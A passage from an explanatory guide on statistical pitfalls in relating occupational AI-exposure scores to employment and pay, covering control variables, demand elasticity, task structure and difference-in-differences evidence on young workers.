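| Loan analysts | Finance | 0.9 | $88,000 |

A line through all four occupations rises by $8,200 for every 0.1 of exposure, because finance pays more than food service and is more exposed. With fixed effects for the occupation groups, the line falls by $2,000 for every 0.1, because within each group the more exposed occupation pays less.

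Group fixed effects remove all average differences between groups, measured or not, including any effect of AI that a whole group shares. If AI cut hiring equally in all computer occupations and did not change hiring in construction, a regression with major-group fixed effects would show no effect.

Major-group fixed effects also make errors in the score matter more. Suppose a score has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of its variance is true differences between occupations and 30% is error. A true slope of −10 is then estimated as −7. If 50 of the 70 points of true variance lie between major groups, fixed effects leave only 20. They leave nearly all 30 points of error, because errors mostly cancel in the group averages. The reliability falls to about 0.4 and the slope to about −4. A reader could easily mistake that drop for confounding, although the example has none.

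### Working conditions and physical demands

Yu asked in late 2026 whether the occupations that AI could affect are the dull, dirty and dangerous ones, and reported the same association with different sets of controls. The outcome is a score built from 21 O\*NET ratings. Eight concern danger, such as hazardous equipment and infections. Eight concern dirt and discomfort, such as noise, heat and cramped positions. Five concern dullness, such as repetitive motions, a pace set by machines and little freedom to make decisions. The three areas count equally. Yu regressed this score on GPT-4's beta ratings and on the AIOE separately.

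The coefficients show how many standard deviations the working-conditions score changes when exposure rises by one standard deviation. Every occupation counts equally:

| What the regression holds constant | Beta score | AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.674 | −0.793 |
| Major group | −0.350 | −0.528 |
| Major group, physical demands, preparation and pay | −0.095 (−0.214 to 0.023) | −0.186 (−0.320 to −0.052) |

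Brackets show 95 percent intervals, and the last row covers slightly fewer occupations. "Preparation" means the Job Zone. More exposed occupations have better working conditions in every row, but much of that association comes from differences between broad job families, and the last set of controls removes much of the rest.

Nearly all of the final drop comes from adding a score for physical demands, which Yu built from O\*NET ratings of climbing, kneeling, bending and standing. In the sample used for the controls, adding this score moved the coefficient for the beta score from −0.343 to −0.093. Adding preparation and pay then changed it by only 0.002. With all the controls included, the beta score accounts for 1.1 percent of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained, and the AIOE accounts for 2.4 percent. Weighting occupations by employment raises these shares to 3.4 and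 7.6 percent.

With either way of weighting, the interval for the beta score includes zero and the interval for the AIOE doesn't. This doesn't show that only the AIOE is related to working conditions. The two intervals overlap from −0.214 to −0.052, and Yu points out that the study doesn't test the difference between the two estimates. The beta score's interval, −0.214 to 0.023, is compatible with no association, but also with a stronger one than the AIOE's estimate.

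Whether to control for physical demands is debatable. Kneeling and bending are close to "cramped workspace or awkward positions", one of the ratings in the outcome, so controlling for them nearly holds part of the outcome constant, which shrinks almost any association. The four physical-demand ratings remove most of the association when used as controls, but the coefficient stays negative when Yu instead includes them in the working-conditions score as a fourth area. Yu presents the adjusted numbers as descriptive and says the drop doesn't show that physical demands caused the original association.

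Yu also split the dullness ratings into two measures, one for repetition and machine pacing and one for lack of discretion. With major groups held constant, the beta score's coefficient is −0.102 for repetition and machine pacing, with an interval that includes zero, and −0.334 for lack of discretion. So the finding that exposed jobs are less dull mostly means that people in them have more say over their work.

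### When the score and the controls overlap

Adding a control that is closely related to the score makes the estimate less precise. This problem is called collinearity. Compared with a regression in which the two are unrelated, and with the same amount of unexplained variation in the outcome, the standard error of the score's coefficient grows by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the score and the control. With Rai's correlations, the factors are:

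| Score and control | r | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE and routine task intensity | −0.33 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4's ratings and cognitive ability | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| AIOE and cognitive ability | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| AIOE and manual ability | −0.91 | 2.41 |

With several controls, r² is the share of the score's variance that all of them explain together. Eight earlier measures of automation and task content explain 71 percent of the variance in Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, so including all eight as controls would make the standard error on the score's coefficient about 1.9 times as large.

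In the worked example with a true slope of −0.1, the regression on 750 occupations has a standard error of about 0.06, even if the occupations are independent. The 95% confidence interval would typically run from about −0.22 to 0.02, so the researcher could not rule out a slope of zero even with the right controls and the right sign. The usual remedy of collecting more data isn't available, because there are no more occupations to add.

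Collinearity doesn't bias the estimate, so it is no reason to drop a confounder. In the example, dropping cognitive content would give a precise but wrong estimate of 0.41. The interval is wide with the control included because occupations with equal cognitive content differ too little in exposure to estimate the exposure coefficient precisely.

The same difficulty affects the opposite pay coefficients that Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found for assisting and replacing use of Claude. The two kinds of use differ widely only in a few occupations, including postsecondary teachers, software developers and computer programmers, where assisting use is 40 to 74 percent higher than replacing use. All three pay well above the average of $37.62 an hour. Rerunning the regression without them would show how much the contrast in coefficients depends on them.

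The order in which variables enter also affects how much each appears to explain. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates average exposure for 141 countries. National income alone explains 77 percent of the differences between countries, the white-collar share of employment alone explains 91 percent, and together they explain 93 percent. Income therefore accounts for 77 points if it enters first and 2 points if it enters second. Most of what income explains is shared with white-collar work, so neither figure is its "true" contribution. Likewise, Yu's physical demands entered before preparation and pay, so the amount attributed to them includes whatever they share with those two variables.

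### Controls that AI may have changed

Some controls make an estimate worse, most clearly characteristics that AI may have changed before they were measured. Current pay is a tempting control of this kind because it is in the same file as employment.

Suppose an occupation paid $60,000 before AI. AI weakens demand for its workers, so pay falls to $57,000 and employment falls by 1 percent. Over the same period, employment grows by 5 percent in unexposed occupations that paid $60,000 and by 4 percent in those that paid $57,000. The exposed occupation does 6 percentage points worse than occupations that had the same pay before AI, but 5 points worse than those that have the same pay now. Controlling for current pay hides a sixth of the effect on employment, because the fall in pay changed the occupation's comparison group.

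Using pay from before the technology arrived avoids this. A study of what has happened since ChatGPT would use the wage survey from May 2022 or earlier. O\*NET ratings used as controls also need to predate the technology, so the 2026 ratings in Yu's study would be a poor control in a study of AI's effect on jobs.

Economists call such variables "bad controls" and usually advise leaving them out. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, argue that this is often bad advice. They define a bad control as a variable that the treatment changes and that also matters for how the outcome would have developed without the treatment. Including it biases the estimate, but leaving it out assumes that it was never needed as a control. They set out conditions under which controlling for the variable's pre-treatment value is enough. Where those conditions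 fail, they estimate what the variable would have been without the treatment and control for that instead.

The test case is the effect of losing a job on later earnings, with a numerical score for the worker's occupation as the control. Losing a job lowers that score because people often end up in a different occupation. The new methods give an earnings loss roughly 30 percent smaller than the two usual approaches, including the score as it is or leaving it out.

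A control variable can also bias the results even if it was measured early. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting only for earlier variables that influence the treatment, the outcome or both, directly or indirectly. Suppose a newspaper printed a list of "jobs at risk" in 2021 and included an occupation if its work suited software or if it was already shrinking. The list itself had no effect on anything. But any listed occupation whose work didn't suit software must have been shrinking, so controlling for being on the list would make exposed occupations look healthier than they are.

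People often treat the coefficients of the controls as findings too. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, for instance, write that AI exposure has less influence on wages than industry, age, education, gender, race and job content. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) explains that controls are included to block other paths between the variable of interest and the outcome, and that their own coefficients measure effects only if the regression includes everything else that directly influences the outcome. If a wage regression also controls for job content, the education coefficient leaves out one of the main ways education raises pay, which is getting people into different jobs.

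### Which versions to report

If a control could reasonably be included or left out, a table should show results with and without it. This applies to cognitive content, which may be a confounder or what exposure consists of, to physical demands in Yu's study, and to major occupational groups whenever AI could affect a whole group at once. The results without controls describe the occupations as they are, while the results with controls compare occupations that are similar in certain respects, which the caption should name.

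Eloundou and colleagues regress their own score on earlier exposure measures, both with and without the logarithm of pay as a control. For GPT-4's main ratings, the coefficient on the AIOE is 0.010 and not significant with pay included, but 0.025 and significant at the 5 percent level without it. A reader who saw only one of these results would form a firmer view of the AIOE than the data support.

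A compact table for a study of pay might have four rows: no controls, major-group fixed effects, fixed effects plus cognitive content, and fixed effects plus every control. All four should use the same occupations. If the sign of the exposure coefficient changes between rows, the summary should include that change and the control that caused it.

### Why a stable coefficient does not prove cause

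When adding controls barely changes a coefficient, researchers often infer that controlling for unmeasured characteristics probably wouldn't change it much either. That inference holds only if the unmeasured characteristics resemble the measured ones.

In the example with cognitive content, suppose the researcher has no cognitive index but has data on how much night work each occupation involves. Night work affects pay but is unrelated to exposure and cognitive content. Adding it as a control raises the share of pay differences that the regression explains from 17 to 27 percent and leaves the exposure coefficient at 0.41. The slope at equal cognitive content is still −0.1, even though the better fit and stable coefficient make the estimate look robust. Adding ten more controls of the same kind would not move the coefficient toward −0.1.

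*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) examines the most common formal version of this check, which Emily Oster developed. It uses a number called delta, which measures how strongly the treatment is linked to the omitted variables relative to the measured controls. Researchers usually report how large delta would have to be to reduce the effect to exactly zero, and they regard values above 1 as reassuring.

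But an effect can change sign without passing through zero as delta changes, because several different effects can fit the same value of delta. In one of Masten and Poirier's examples, from a published study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, a delta of 0.586 is enough to make the effect negative, although making it zero takes a delta of −32, which on its own would suggest a very robust result. They prove that, unless the researcher also limits how large the bias can be, the delta needed to change the sign is never above 1, so no result counts as robust to a change of sign by the usual standard.

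The formula for omitted-variable bias gives a more direct check. To account for all of a raw slope of 0.41, an omitted characteristic that has a correlation of 0.7 with the score would need an effect on pay of 0.41 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Someone who knows the occupations can then judge whether such a characteristic exists. Cognitive content plausibly has an effect that large on pay. The candidates are different for recent changes in employment, and strong ones include education and remote work.

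## Working out what a score implies for jobs and pay

Even a perfect exposure score could not predict whether AI will raise or lower employment. If a researcher also controlled for every confounder, the slope would show AI's effect on employment, but only after the fact. When staff need less time for each piece of work, an employer can lay some of them off or sell more of the work. The outcome depends on how much more customers would buy, which tasks AI takes over and how the tasks in a job fit together.

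### How much more customers buy when the price falls

If AI doubles the speed of 40 percent of the work in a job, workers who used to spend 40 of every 100 hours on that part now spend 20. The same output takes 80 hours, so labour per unit of output falls by 20 percent.

Suppose the price also falls by 20 percent. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If it is the same at every price, sales are multiplied by 0.8 to the power of −ε, and

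employment after ÷ employment before = 0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1 − ε)

| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | 0 |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

If each worker produces 25 percent more, sales have to grow by 25 percent for everyone to keep their job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay by Alex Imas and a co-author, gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day until better tools let each of them make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine of the workers lose their jobs.

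The example assumes that every worker uses the AI, that it costs nothing, and that wages, hours and quality stay the same. It also assumes that labour is the only cost and that customers get the whole saving. The last two assumptions strongly affect the result. If the occupation's labour makes up half of the product's cost, the price falls by only 10 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 6 percent instead of rising by 12, and it grows only if the elasticity is above 2.1. The results are the same if labour is the only cost but the employer keeps half of the saving.

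Bookkeeping is a tiny share of a car factory's costs, so cheaper bookkeeping will not sell more cars. Bookkeeping jobs there can still grow if managers start asking for more of the work, such as weekly cost reports instead of monthly ones. The relevant elasticity is then that of the employer's own demand for the occupation's work.

If demand rises and qualified people are scarce, part of the effect will be higher pay instead of more jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* says its index does not predict net employment, partly because it is uncertain whether demand will rise, and partly because the wages an employer saves may not cover the cost of training an AI system for the work.

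This arithmetic isn't evidence about any real occupation, but it shows that predicting employment from an exposure table also requires each occupation's share of the product's cost, how much of the saving reaches customers, and the price elasticity of demand for the product. Exposure and employment growth should be negatively correlated if most exposed occupations face elasticities below 1, and positively correlated if most face high ones.

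### Exposure spread over the whole job or concentrated in a few tasks

Workers in two jobs with the same average exposure can have very different amounts of other work to do. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic switching systems that displaced telephone operators with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists can spend the time they save on research, but the operators had no other tasks to move to.

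Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, put this into a formula. In their model, two numbers summarise how AI affects a firm's demand for an occupation relative to its other occupations. One is the mean exposure of the occupation's tasks, m, as in an ordinary score. The other is the concentration of that exposure:

concentration = w₁(e₁ − m)² + w₂(e₂ − m)² + … + wₙ(eₙ − m)²

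where e is a task's exposure and w its weight. Here are two invented jobs with five equally important tasks each:

| | Exposure of the five tasks | Mean | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Job B | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The model predicts that job B does better, because its workers can move their time to the three tasks that aren't exposed to AI. Higher mean exposure reduces demand for an occupation only if AI replaces labour more easily than the firm can replace other occupations' work with this one's, so the effect also depends on the firm's elasticity of substitution between occupations.

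To test this, Hampole and colleagues used résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They used the résumés to find employees who build AI applications at publicly traded US companies, and a language model to extract what each application does. They then matched the applications to O\*NET tasks with similar meaning. An occupation's exposure therefore varies by firm and year.

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ in other ways from those that don't. Hampole and colleagues therefore also used an instrument, something that shifts adoption but should not affect employment in any other way. Theirs is based on where each firm recruited its graduates in 2005–09. Some universities later sent far more graduates into AI work than others, and firms that already recruited from them could adopt AI more easily. The banks BNY Mellon and State Street, for example, do similar business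 but hired from different universities.

The table shows the change in employment over five years for one standard deviation more of each measure:

| | Without the instrument | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure of the occupation's tasks | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Concentration of exposure | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| The firm's overall use of AI | +10% to +11% | almost +20% |

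The effects weakened slightly but remained when Hampole and colleagues left out the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers and the companies that employed the most of them.

A table with only average scores would lead a reader to understate the direct loss. Mean exposure and its concentration have a correlation of about 0.67, because AI that affects a job strongly tends to affect some of its tasks much more than others. In the version Hampole and colleagues prefer, the effects of mean and concentration are −14.5 and +7.5 percent. By the formula for omitted-variable bias, a regression on the mean alone would find roughly −14.5 + 7.5 × 0.67 = −9.5 percent, about a third less than the direct loss.

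Firms that adopt AI grow and employ more people in exposed occupations, which makes the direct effect of exposure even harder to see in a national table. Mean exposure directly reduces the employment share of the best-paid jobs by about 7 percent over five years, but their share rises by about 3 percent once the other two effects are added. For the middle 60 percent of the pay range, the net effect is close to zero.

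Relative employment can also fall in occupations with little exposure. It fell 4.6 percent in food preparation and serving, largely because employers there rarely adopt AI and so grow more slowly. It fell 2.2 percent in business and financial occupations, which AI affects directly. A researcher who saw only the scores and these two results would conclude that exposure protects jobs, although AI was replacing labour in the exposed tasks.

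The evidence is unusually detailed, but it mostly predates generative AI, covers only public companies, and leaves out computer and mathematical occupations. Because the method compares occupations and firms with one another, it cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment.

Measuring concentration requires a graded exposure score for each task. If every task is labelled either 0 or 1, a job with a mean of m always has a concentration of m × (1 − m), so concentration adds no information beyond the mean. The 0.5 in beta scores doesn't provide this grading, because it marks tasks that need additional software rather than tasks with a smaller time saving. Raters would have to estimate how much time AI saves on each task, and ideally the researcher would also know which employers use AI.

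Even then, a single figure may not fit everyone in the occupation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* points out that younger and less experienced workers tend to do a narrower set of tasks. If AI can do most of those tasks, a junior worker's job is like A but with much higher exposure, while a senior colleague's job is like B.

### Whether AI takes the expert tasks or the simple ones

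Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, report what happened to the two occupations:

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Average real hourly pay, 1980 | Average real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
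| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Employment in the first occupation fell by about a third while its pay rose by 39 percent. Employment in the second nearly tripled while its pay fell by 13 percent.

Autor and Thompson attribute the opposite changes in pay and employment for accounting and inventory clerks to the tasks that remained after computerisation. Computers took over the simpler bookkeeping tasks of accounting clerks, leaving problems that require specialised knowledge. Fewer people can do that work, so pay rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices. Most of the remaining work was counting, stocking and weighing, which many more people can do, so employment rose and pay fell.

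The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that someone who can do a difficult task can also do every easier one, but not the reverse. The second is that everyone in an occupation must do all its remaining tasks, so an employer cannot assign the hard ones to a few specialists.

A small example shows why an exposure score cannot capture this. A job has four equally important tasks, with difficulty ratings of 1, 1, 3 and 3, and AI takes over two of them. If it takes the easy ones, the average difficulty rises from 2 to 3, and if it takes the hard ones, it falls to 1. The job is 50 percent exposed either way. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) make the same comparison for an occupation that loses 25 percent of its tasks:

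| | Expert tasks automated | Inexpert tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Up | Up |
| Average expertise | Down | Up |
| Employment | Up | Unchanged or down |
| Pay | Unchanged or down | Up |

If pay rises and employment falls in half of exposed occupations, and the reverse happens in the other half, exposure may be uncorrelated with both pay growth and employment growth. Pay growth and employment growth would still be negatively correlated with each other among exposed occupations, which researchers can check with data that most tables already contain. Rising pay in an exposed occupation therefore isn't proof of rising demand for its workers.

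To test the theory, Autor and Thompson measured how expert a task is by the words in its description, assuming that expert tasks need rarer words that belong to one field. They then compared the government's task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost or gained. When an occupation's average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay grew about 2 percent more per decade and its employment about 5 percent less, other things equal. The number of tasks mattered separately, and occupations that gained tasks grew in both pay and employment.

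These patterns are clear on average but leave most of the differences between occupations unexplained. Telephone operators and a few others did not fit because machines took over nearly the whole job. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another explanation for the accounting clerks: customers may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above 1. An occupation's average pay can also rise because its lowest-paid members leave.

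More recent evidence supports only part of the theory. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey that uses beta scores and hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. Postings in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1 percent, but only automation that lowers the required expertise predicted stagnating wages and job losses. The wage result fits Autor and Thompson's theory, but the job losses contradict it, since lower requirements should let more people into an occupation. New workers may take years to arrive, which the earlier data would capture because they cover four decades. Another possible explanation is that generative AI reduces demand for these occupations by more than easier entry adds to their supply of workers.

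The data for such a test are not hard to assemble. A researcher could take each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, rate their difficulty, and calculate how the average changes when the exposed tasks are removed. Adding that change as a second variable alongside the exposure score would let a regression distinguish accounting clerks from inventory clerks.

### When one task's value depends on the others

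An average score treats tasks as separate, so automating a quarter of a job always counts the same. But in many jobs, one badly done task spoils the rest. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb model such a job by multiplying together the quality of its tasks. The economist Michael Kremer named this kind of production "O-ring" in 1993, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

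A worker in the model has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spreads the same hours over fewer tasks and does each of them better. Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, and two hours on a task produce a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task with a quality of 0.6, the worker has 2.67 hours for each of the other three, and their quality rises to 1.33. Output is then 0.6 × 1.33³ = 1.42.

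| Tasks automated | Share of tasks automated | Output, machine quality 0.6 | Output, machine quality 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.42 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.44 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.86 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The machine with a quality of 0.6 is worse than the worker at the start, but giving it one task raises output by 42 percent. Any quality above 0.42 would raise output. In the last row there is no worker left, and an employer might still prefer that arrangement because it saves a wage.

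Doubling the time a worker spends on a task surely doesn't always double its quality. If quality grows with the square root of time instead, the machine's quality must be at least 0.65 for the first task to be worth automating. Concentrating on fewer tasks still helps, but much less.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation and that ordinary exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. Whether more output per worker leads to more jobs still depends on the elasticity of demand.

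Imas and his co-author add that employers have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. A $10 million system that takes over the only task left in a job saves the employer the whole wage, but if the job has 19 other tasks, the employer still needs the worker. Imas and his co-author therefore worry more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, although the consultants have much higher exposure scores.

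If this model is right, pay should rise with exposure over much of the range, and jobs should disappear when AI can do nearly all of the work. A straight line fitted to this pattern could slope up, slope down or be flat, depending on how many occupations are close to full automation. Good results for exposed workers under one generation of AI would be weak evidence of how they will fare under the next, which may be able to do the last remaining tasks.

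There is less evidence for this model than for the other two, since the paper is theoretical. Imas and his co-author point to radiology, where regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools that help doctors without replacing them. That fits the model but doesn't test it, because nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would employ without the tools. In a field experiment, supermarket cashiers worked harder on their remaining task when a machine took over the other, which supports one part of the model more directly.

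O\*NET does not record the order of tasks or which tasks depend on one another. Lund and colleagues summarise a model by Demirer and others in which order matters because AI works best on an unbroken chain of steps. If AI can do steps 2, 3 and 4 of a six-step job, a person hands work over once and takes it back once. If it can do steps 1, 3 and 5, the work changes hands five times, and the employer may decide not to use AI. Half the steps are exposed in both cases. Job postings and workflow studies could supply some of the missing information.

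Employers can also change which tasks belong to a job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes between employers posting a different mix of jobs in response to AI and rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. A score based on a fixed list of tasks cannot reflect those rewritten tasks.

### How large opposite effects produce a flat line

The following invented table has ten occupations, two at each of five scores. The assumptions are the same as in the first example, including that AI halves the time for the exposed share of the work. One occupation in each pair has a demand elasticity of 0.5 and the other 1.5.

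| Score | Employment change, elasticity 0.5 | Employment change, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −5% | +5% |
| 0.4 | −11% | +12% |
| 0.6 | −16% | +20% |
| 0.8 | −23% | +29% |

Across the ten occupations, the correlation (r) between exposure and employment change is 0.07. The fitted line rises by only 0.4 percentage points for every 0.1 of exposure, although AI has changed employment by 5 percent or more in eight of the ten. When the two groups are fitted separately, the line falls by 2.8 points per 0.1 of exposure in the first group and rises by 3.6 points in the second.

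The pooled slope is an average of the two, so it depends on how many occupations of each kind are in the table. If four out of five had the low elasticity, the slope would be −1.5 points per 0.1. A reader might conclude that AI modestly reduces employment in exposed jobs, which would be wrong for every occupation with a score above zero. Weighting by employment would also change the slope, because it changes the mix.

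Elasticity is only one possible explanation for this result. The occupations in each pair could just as well differ in how concentrated their exposure is or in whether AI takes over their expert tasks. Official projections for web developers and customer service representatives also diverge in this way, as do those for accountants and payroll clerks in the Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a similar distinction in payroll data between AI that automates work and AI that assists people.

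If a line is flat because opposite effects cancel out, the growth rates in the scatterplot should spread out as exposure rises. In the table, the gap within a pair widens from zero at a score of 0 to 52 points at 0.8. In real data, growth may always have varied more among exposed occupations, so the spread should be compared with the spread in a period before AI could have mattered.

If the spread has widened, the next step is to fit separate slopes for groups that the theories predict will differ, such as occupations whose expert tasks are exposed and those whose simple tasks are exposed. The researcher has to define the groups before looking at the outcomes, because trying many splits makes false positives more likely. Smaller groups also mean wider confidence intervals, so the estimates may be too imprecise to show whether the groups differ.

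Without such a split, the pooled line is a poor guide to any single occupation. At a score of 0.8 it predicts employment growth of about 3 percent, but one of the two occupations with that score shrinks by 23 percent and the other grows by 29 percent.

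## Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Exposed occupations paid more, employed more graduates and had less unemployment long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A table for a single year mixes these old differences with whatever AI has changed since. Researchers can remove the lasting differences by comparing how much each group of occupations changed over the same period. Many of the best-known studies of AI and jobs from 2025 and 2026 do this, but their results differ, largely because they measure different outcomes for different groups of people.

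### A two-by-two comparison

Difference-in-differences takes the change in an outcome for more exposed occupations and subtracts the change for less exposed ones. In this invented table, the outcome is employment:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 200,000 | 190,000 | −5% |
| Less exposed occupations | 100,000 | 104,000 | +4% |

The estimate is −5 − 4 = −9 percentage points. The method only assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If so, the more exposed occupations would have had 208,000 jobs in 2025. The assumption can hold even though one group is twice as large as the other and its workers may earn more. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe 2025 without AI.

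The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or proportions. In *AI and jobs*, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag report that unemployment rose between 2022 and early 2025 by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.94 points for the least exposed fifth. The difference of −0.64 points makes exposure look protective, but exposed workers had lower unemployment to begin with. If the rates had started at 2 and 6 percent (invented figures), both would have risen by about 15 percent, and the proportional changes would barely differ. A mild downturn that raised everyone's unemployment by the same proportion would therefore appear, in percentage points, to hurt less exposed workers more.

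### How an earlier trend can produce the result

An event study repeats the calculation for every month or year, always relative to the same base period, so readers can also see what the gap did before the event. Here are three invented histories of the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations, in percentage points relative to 2022:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
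|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden break | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| Steady decline | +9 | +6 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| Boom and return | −9 | −3 | +3 | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |

A two-by-two table of 2022 and 2025 gives −9 points for every row. In the steady decline, exposed occupations were already losing 3 points a year, so AI may have had no effect. In the boom and return, the pandemic helped exposed occupations, perhaps because people could do the work at home, and by 2025 they were back where they were in 2019. Only the sudden break suggests a cause that began around the end of 2022, which may or may not be AI.

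A researcher can subtract the earlier trend, which changes the estimate for the steady decline from −9 to zero, but this assumes the trend would have continued. An earlier trend can also matter when it is too small to be statistically significant. Suppose the true gap was falling by 1 point a year and each estimate has a margin of error of 3 points. The 2-point fall from 2020 to 2022 would not be significant, but the same trend would account for 3 of the 9 points by 2025.

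The start of the "after" period is also unclear. Frank and colleagues point out that language models improved continuously before and after November 2022, so ChatGPT's release changed public awareness more than it changed what AI could do. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) suggests that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for its effects on graduates to show. If AI had no effect for three years and then cut employment by 8 percent in the fourth, an average over all four years would show a fall of only 2 percent.

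### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports the finding that has drawn the most attention. The August 2026 version follows full-time employees at the same ADP client firms up to June 2026 and sorts their occupations into five groups by GPT-4's beta ratings from 2023.

Across all ages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide job displacement. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The results are very different for workers aged 22 to 25:

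| Occupations | Share of this age group's jobs, November 2022 | Change to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% |
| All | 100% | −2% |

The difference-in-differences is −21 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the same gap as a shortfall. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in November 2022, there are now 89, and there would be 110 if employment had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. Since 89 ÷ 110 is 0.81, employment is 19 percent below where it would have been. The number of young workers in the exposed occupations fell by 11 percent, not 19 percent, and the rest of the shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

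The shortfall has widened to 19 percent, from 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a different method, a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19 percent figure is therefore comparable with the 15 percent figure but not with the earlier two.

As a second comparison, employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. If demand for the output of these occupations had simply collapsed, older workers' employment should have fallen too.

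The gap among young workers comes from hiring. Separation rates, which measure how often people quit or lose their jobs, fell at least as much for exposed young workers as for less exposed ones. Employers may be using AI for work they used to give to beginners, but anything else that makes employers hire less without firing anyone could produce the same pattern, since people looking for a first job depend most on hiring. In response, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, who depend less on entering exposed work straight from college.

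The association between AI use and employment also depends on how people use AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues entered three measures of Claude usage together, young people's employment was about 10 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of use that hands the task to the AI. Use that assists the worker had no detectable association with young people's employment and a small positive one with employment among workers over 40. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. However, the earliest of these usage data came out in March 2025, so they describe AI use after part of the decline had already happened.

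Base pay hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs.

### Education, the pandemic boom and national surveys

The table compares young people's employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using data from firms that ADP has served since 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. Adding an occupation's share of college graduates as a control changes the estimates most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

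| What the regression holds constant | Gap in growth, ages 22–25 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Education may be a confounder, for example if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared. It may also be part of how AI affects employment, since language models are good at the written, codified knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −18 and −9 as the ends of a range. The data can't narrow it much, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. In occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell with only small differences by exposure.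 In occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones shrank and the others grew, which a decline in the quality of graduates would not explain.

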